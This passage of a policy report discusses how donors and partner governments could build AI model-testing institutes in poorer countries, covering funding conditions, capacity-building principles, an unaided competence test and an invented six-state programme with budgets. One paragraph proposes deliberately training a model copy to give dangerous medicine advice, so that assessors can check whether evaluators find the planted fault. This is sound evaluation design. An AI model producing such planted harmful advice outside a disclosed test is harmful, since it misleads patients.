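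But medicine already had thousands of people who could run a trial, so the editors only had to change what those people reported. New York City's law on hiring algorithms is less encouraging. It requires a yearly bias audit, but fewer than 5 percent of the employers it covers published one, even though the city has far more auditors than most partner states. A requirement therefore needs enforcement as well as money.

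Okolo and Raji give reasons to start by building skills. Many universities in poorer countries lack specialist teachers, up-to-date courses and computing power. If a funder demanded 30 independent evaluations next year in a country with three evaluators, foreign firms such as Eticas would probably do nearly all of them.

Still, a country can't wait for its universities to improve before it tests anything. People also learn by doing the work, as the Kenyan staff did when they moved from marking answers to writing tasks. A funder could begin with the one or two systems that affect people most, and require any foreign evaluator to work with local staff who would lead the next evaluation. The requirement could then expand as more people become able to meet it.

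Conditions set from outside also have drawbacks. Okolo and Raji summarise the arguments of critics of the EU's influence on other countries' laws, who say that imported rules may not fit a country's social norms, economy or ability to enforce them. A funder's condition could be worse in one respect, because no local parliament has voted on it. A government that dislikes the terms might also turn to a lender that sets no such conditions.

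Galdon Clavell and Magaard recognise the danger and say that the regions where the systems run must build and keep the capacity to evaluate them. In the contract, the funder could insist that an evaluation takes place, that its own staff cannot edit the findings, and that the public can read them with personal data removed. The partner state's regulator could choose the questions, the evaluators and the level of error it will accept.

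The same terms should apply when the funder is close to the supplier. In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership that will provide grants, model credits and technical support for health, education and economic mobility in poorer countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard fear that many services will come to depend on one company for both the model and the benchmarks. A health ministry that accepts such help could ask for the right to test the service on a competing model too, and for enough money to do so after the credits run out.

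## Planning a support programme and checking that it works

A donor and a partner government that want to build a testing team can draw on several sets of principles for working together that the cyber field has already agreed on. Donors have found it easier to endorse these principles than to follow them.

### The principles and how far donors followed them

In 2017, Hohmann and colleagues proposed five principles for donors: coordinate, combine cybersecurity and development expertise, let the recipient country take ownership, make results last, and learn from past projects. In 2021, a UN working group on the security of information technology agreed on a longer list of principles. *Capacity-building* (Makumane and Martynova, 2026), a chapter in a UN research institute's study of the negotiations, reports that the group wanted assistance to be sustainable, evidence-based, politically neutral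 and transparent, and to respect state sovereignty.

The *Accra Call for Cyber Resilient Development*, from a 2023 conference in Ghana, sets out 16 voluntary actions. Among other things, supporters say they are willing to help developing countries lead coordination, to measure results with methods from development aid, and to combine foreign aid with domestic money. More than eighty governments and other organisations had endorsed it by May 2025, according to GFCE.

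The Call sets no spending targets, and its only timetable is a review every two years. The GFCE leads this review, although it also promotes the Call and organises the conference where the review takes place.

Donors and partners have probably made the most progress on mutual help. Makumane and Martynova describe countries that both give and receive help. Montenegro, for example, hosts a training centre for the Western Balkans and also benefits from European Commission projects.

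The record on ownership is worse. Barmpaliou and Pawlak find that donors often choose projects to align partners with the donors' own view of cyberspace, not to meet needs the partners have identified. Competition between donors gives partner governments more offers, but it can encourage them to accept short-term gains. The American cuts of 2025 and the weak evidence on results showed that progress on sustainability and learning was limited too.

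States also disagreed about what they had endorsed. Some took "politically neutral" to mean that UN texts should not praise particular organisations, while others saw naming successful ones as simple transparency. Some took "without conditions" to rule out political demands by donors. Others also objected to tying funding to technical benchmarks, and their reading would rule out paying a testing team only after it passes an assessment.

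A funder and a partner government can avoid some of these arguments by writing each principle as a term that either of them can check:

| Principle | Possible term in the agreement |
|---|---|
| Ownership | The partner government chooses the questions and can reject any visiting expert |
| Sustainability | The government pays a larger share of the costs each year, on a fixed schedule |
| Coordination | All donors use one assessment of needs, and the partner government chairs their meetings |
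| Learning | Outsiders test the institute before, during and after the programme, and publish the results |
| Political neutrality | The donor has no say in which countries' models the institute tests |

### Why donors duplicate one another's work

In 2017, Hohmann and colleagues found that donors were holding workshops for similar people at the same time or soon after one another. Many donors did not publish what they were doing, and one expert called the situation "a mess".

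Donors and contractors also compete. Tereza Horejsova of the GFCE called capacity building a "very competitive environment" at a 2023 Internet Governance Forum session. A contractor that hopes to win a ministry's next project has little reason to tell its rivals what the ministry needs. The ministry may then have to answer the same questions from several donors.

The GFCE's Cybil Portal lets donors look up one another's projects. It also holds about 400 tools and publications, but Barmpaliou and Pawlak note that these come mainly from richer countries and are almost all in English.

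The GFCE also runs a matching service, described in its *Clearing house*. A member country submits a request, which the GFCE passes to working groups whose members know what help is available. The GFCE may then call a meeting of possible supporters. The country chooses who will do the work and is responsible for decisions about it, which is good for its ownership of the project. But the service can only offer help that somebody is willing to provide, and it is unclear how many requests have led to a finished project.

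Regional hubs may be more useful because they let donors meet while still planning their projects. The Pacific hub held regular meetings of the region's major donors for two years. GFCE's own assessment is that these meetings eliminated duplication, but it gives no count of overlapping projects before and after. Other hubs have started similar meetings.

At the UN, many developing countries wanted a central portal and a voluntary fund so they could get help without depending on individual donors. Western governments worried about cost and about duplicating existing services, at a time when members owed the UN $760 million. When the talks ended in 2025, states had agreed to create a portal but had not settled how much it should centralise coordination, and they were still only studying the fund. Both questions now fall to a new permanent UN forum, the Global Mechanism.

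### What exists for AI in 2026

The UN now has a forum for discussing AI capacity building, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 (Karim, 2026, *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens*). Capacity building was one of the proposed themes, according to IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Digital Cooperation Fund's *DCF 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a funding window that supports the Dialogue and a related expert panel.

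Funding for the capacity building itself is at an earlier stage. The Secretary-General set out possible sources in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). According to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*, these include grants that depend on results, bonds backed by donors' future pledges, and debt relief in exchange for spending on AI skills. The Secretary-General's report also proposes a coordination platform.

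In February 2026 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion fund (UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund to ensure AI benefits* (2026)). The amount is a target, and he wants investment in skills, data and computing power. If 1 percent of the full amount went to testing, it would pay for five years of work by about 15 of the hypothetical ten-person teams described earlier.

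The United Nations University runs an AI network with a track for capacity building and training. *UNU Global AI Network Releases 2025 Report* states that 72 percent of the network's members come from the Global South. It lists achievements that include contributions to a book series and help with organising a forum on music, AI and health.

The United Nations Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *Publications* also lists UN overviews of the organisation's own AI capacity-building activities and of financing announcements from 2020 to 2025. These could help donors find gaps, although the announced money may not have been paid out.

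There seems to be no published evidence that any of these efforts has enabled a state to test a model. AI evaluation also seems to lack a dedicated project database or regular regional donor meetings like those in the Pacific. A partner government can start smaller by inviting every donor that funds AI work in the country to one meeting, showing them the same list of needs, and agreeing who will pay for what.

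### Checking whether an institute can work alone

The most direct way to find out whether an institute can test a model is to have it test one without help. Assessors who had no part in the training give the staff an unfamiliar model and a question from a ministry. For example, the health ministry might ask whether a chatbot answering in the national language gives dangerous advice about combining medicines.

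The staff have 15 working days and $3,000 for expenses. They can use public software and guidance, but they can't ask the donor, the partner institute or the assessors for help. The assessors score each of the four steps from 0 to 3:

| Step | What the staff have to do | How the assessors check it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Specify what they will measure, and what result would worry the ministry, before the test starts | Compare the dated plan with the final report |
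| Run | Complete the test and save the settings and transcripts | Have an outside engineer rerun 50 requests |
| Score | Mark the answers, have native speakers check the software's marks, and calculate the uncertainty | Have two other native speakers re-mark 100 answers |
| Publish | Release a report that answers the ministry's question | Ask an official who was not involved to explain the result and its limits |

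The institute passes if it scores at least 2 on every step. If only the total counted, a clear plan and a well-written report could make up for marking the answers wrongly.

Assessors could also test the staff by adding a fault to an open-weight model. They might train a copy to give dangerous advice in a third of its answers about one common medicine, then see whether the staff discover the problem. This would let them compare the staff's findings with a known answer, which is rarely possible. The assessors should reveal the change before publication, so that nobody mistakes the result for a fault in the original model.

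This test measures the institution as well as its staff. The institute fails if a minister blocks the report, even if the technical work was excellent. It also fails if the finance office takes two months to approve a $40 bill for model access.

Counting the people trained would not reveal these problems, and it can even make a struggling institute look better. Suppose two institutes each have six posts, train six people in the first year, and train every replacement over the next four years. The one that loses 15 percent of its staff each year trains about 10 people in total, while the one that loses 40 percent trains about 16 because it has more people to replace.

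### An illustrative programme for six states

The programme below is invented. It uses the earlier assumptions of $30,000 a year for each local evaluator and $12,200 for a question-and-answer test. The other costs are rough guesses.

Before the programme begins, each of the six governments hires three evaluators with its own money. Three states, chosen by lottery, start receiving support in year 1, and the other three start in year 2. Once support begins, each institute has six evaluators and runs three tests a year, for $216,600.

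| Stage | Length | Visiting evaluators per state | Government's share of the institute's costs | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline test | Three weeks | None | Three salaries | Three staff are in post, and a ministry has a question it wants answered |
| Shared work | One year | One full-time | 42 percent | The staff can rerun the joint test on their own accounts and explain any difference in the results |
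| Partner-led work | Two years | Half-time, then one day in four | 61 percent, then 81 percent | The institute passes the unaided test, and the next national budget covers all its costs |
| No outside support | One year | None | 100 percent | The year ends |
| Final check | Three weeks | None | 100 percent | The institute passes the unaided test again |

Most institutes will probably fail the baseline test, but planners can use the reasons for failure to decide what support to offer. For example, a team that can run a good evaluation but has no authority to publish the results needs a decision from its minister more than another training course.

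During the shared year, the three states in each group design a test together and adapt it to their own languages and institutions. The visiting evaluators review the work, but local staff write the tasks, run the software and keep the passwords, because an institute that relied on visitors for these jobs might be unable to run the test after they left.

In the partner-led years, each institute chooses questions with its own ministries and leads one part of a joint test, including the scoring. By the second of these years, visitors should mainly comment on finished drafts. In the year without support, staff can still talk to colleagues abroad, as any institute would, but nobody outside the country pays for or does their work. That year is a longer, more realistic version of the departure check described earlier.

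The donor would spend about $3.9 million over five years:

| Item | Cost | Share of the donor's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Local salaries and tests | $1.52 million | 39 percent |
| Visiting evaluators (10.5 years of work at $150,000 a year) | $1.58 million | 40 percent |
| A coordinator and joint meetings | $0.42 million | 11 percent |
| Independent assessment (36 unaided tests) | $0.41 million | 10 percent |

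The six governments together would spend about $4.6 million, more than the donor would. Any government that could not afford its share should start with a smaller institute.

The visiting evaluators are the largest budget item, so the partner governments should help to choose them and look for candidates in their own region. By year 4, staff from the first three states could do some of the visiting in the other three, which would be cheaper than bringing in foreign experts.

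The conditions should apply to both sides. The donor could commit all three years of funding at the start, so that a change in its annual budget does not end the programme halfway. If an institute misses a condition, it could get up to six more months of help with that weakness. The government's share should still rise on schedule, because otherwise an institute could keep its funding by failing. If the institute fails again, the government could consider joining a regional team.

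### Separating progress from activity

All six institutes take the unaided test at the start and end of every year. The waiting states need their three evaluators from the beginning, because otherwise the comparison would mostly show that an institute with staff does better than one without. Even then, the comparison would measure the effect of the whole package, including the extra posts, and not just the training.

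The invented scores below are averages for each group, out of 12:

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States supported in years 1 to 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| States supported in years 2 to 4 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 |

In year 1 the supported states gain four points and the waiting states gain one. The waiting states may have improved because they had practised the test or because the free software got better. Subtracting their gain gives an estimated effect of (6 − 2) − (3 − 2) = 3 points. The waiting states then make a large gain in year 2, just after their support starts. A general improvement in software would probably have helped both groups at the same time.

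The estimate could be too low if the waiting states learn from the others, which is likely if the institutes publish their tests. A donor should not discourage this just to get a cleaner comparison.

Six states are too few for a convincing randomised trial. A lottery to choose which three get support first has only 20 possible outcomes. Even if all three supported states scored higher than all three waiting states, the lottery would produce that result 1 time in 20 if the programme had no effect. Starting the states in three pairs, a year apart, would allow 90 different orders and a stronger test, but the last pair would have to wait two years.

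Planners can learn more from the small sample by making each measurement more reliable. All six institutes should get the same model and an equivalent question in each round. An experienced institute elsewhere could also take the test, which would show whether the test had become harder since the previous year. Assessors should mark the reports in random order, with country names removed. They may still guess a country from the language, so two people should score each report separately.

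GCSCC's 2024 plan for improving cyber evaluation also proposes research on methods that suit small samples and don't need an experiment. One such method is to write down, before the results come in, what evidence would support each possible explanation. For example, if the visiting evaluators caused the improvement, the mistakes they worked on with staff should become rarer in later reports. If the institute improved mainly because it hired one exceptional engineer, its score should fall when that person is away. The assessors could check this by randomly choosing one staff member to sit out each test.

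The donor and the governments should also decide in advance how they will use the final results. Suppose four of the six institutes pass a year after support ends. The 95 percent confidence interval for the pass rate would run from about 22 to 96 percent, so the donor could not predict whether the programme would work in a seventh state. But it would know which four institutes could test a model without help, and at which step the other two had failed.
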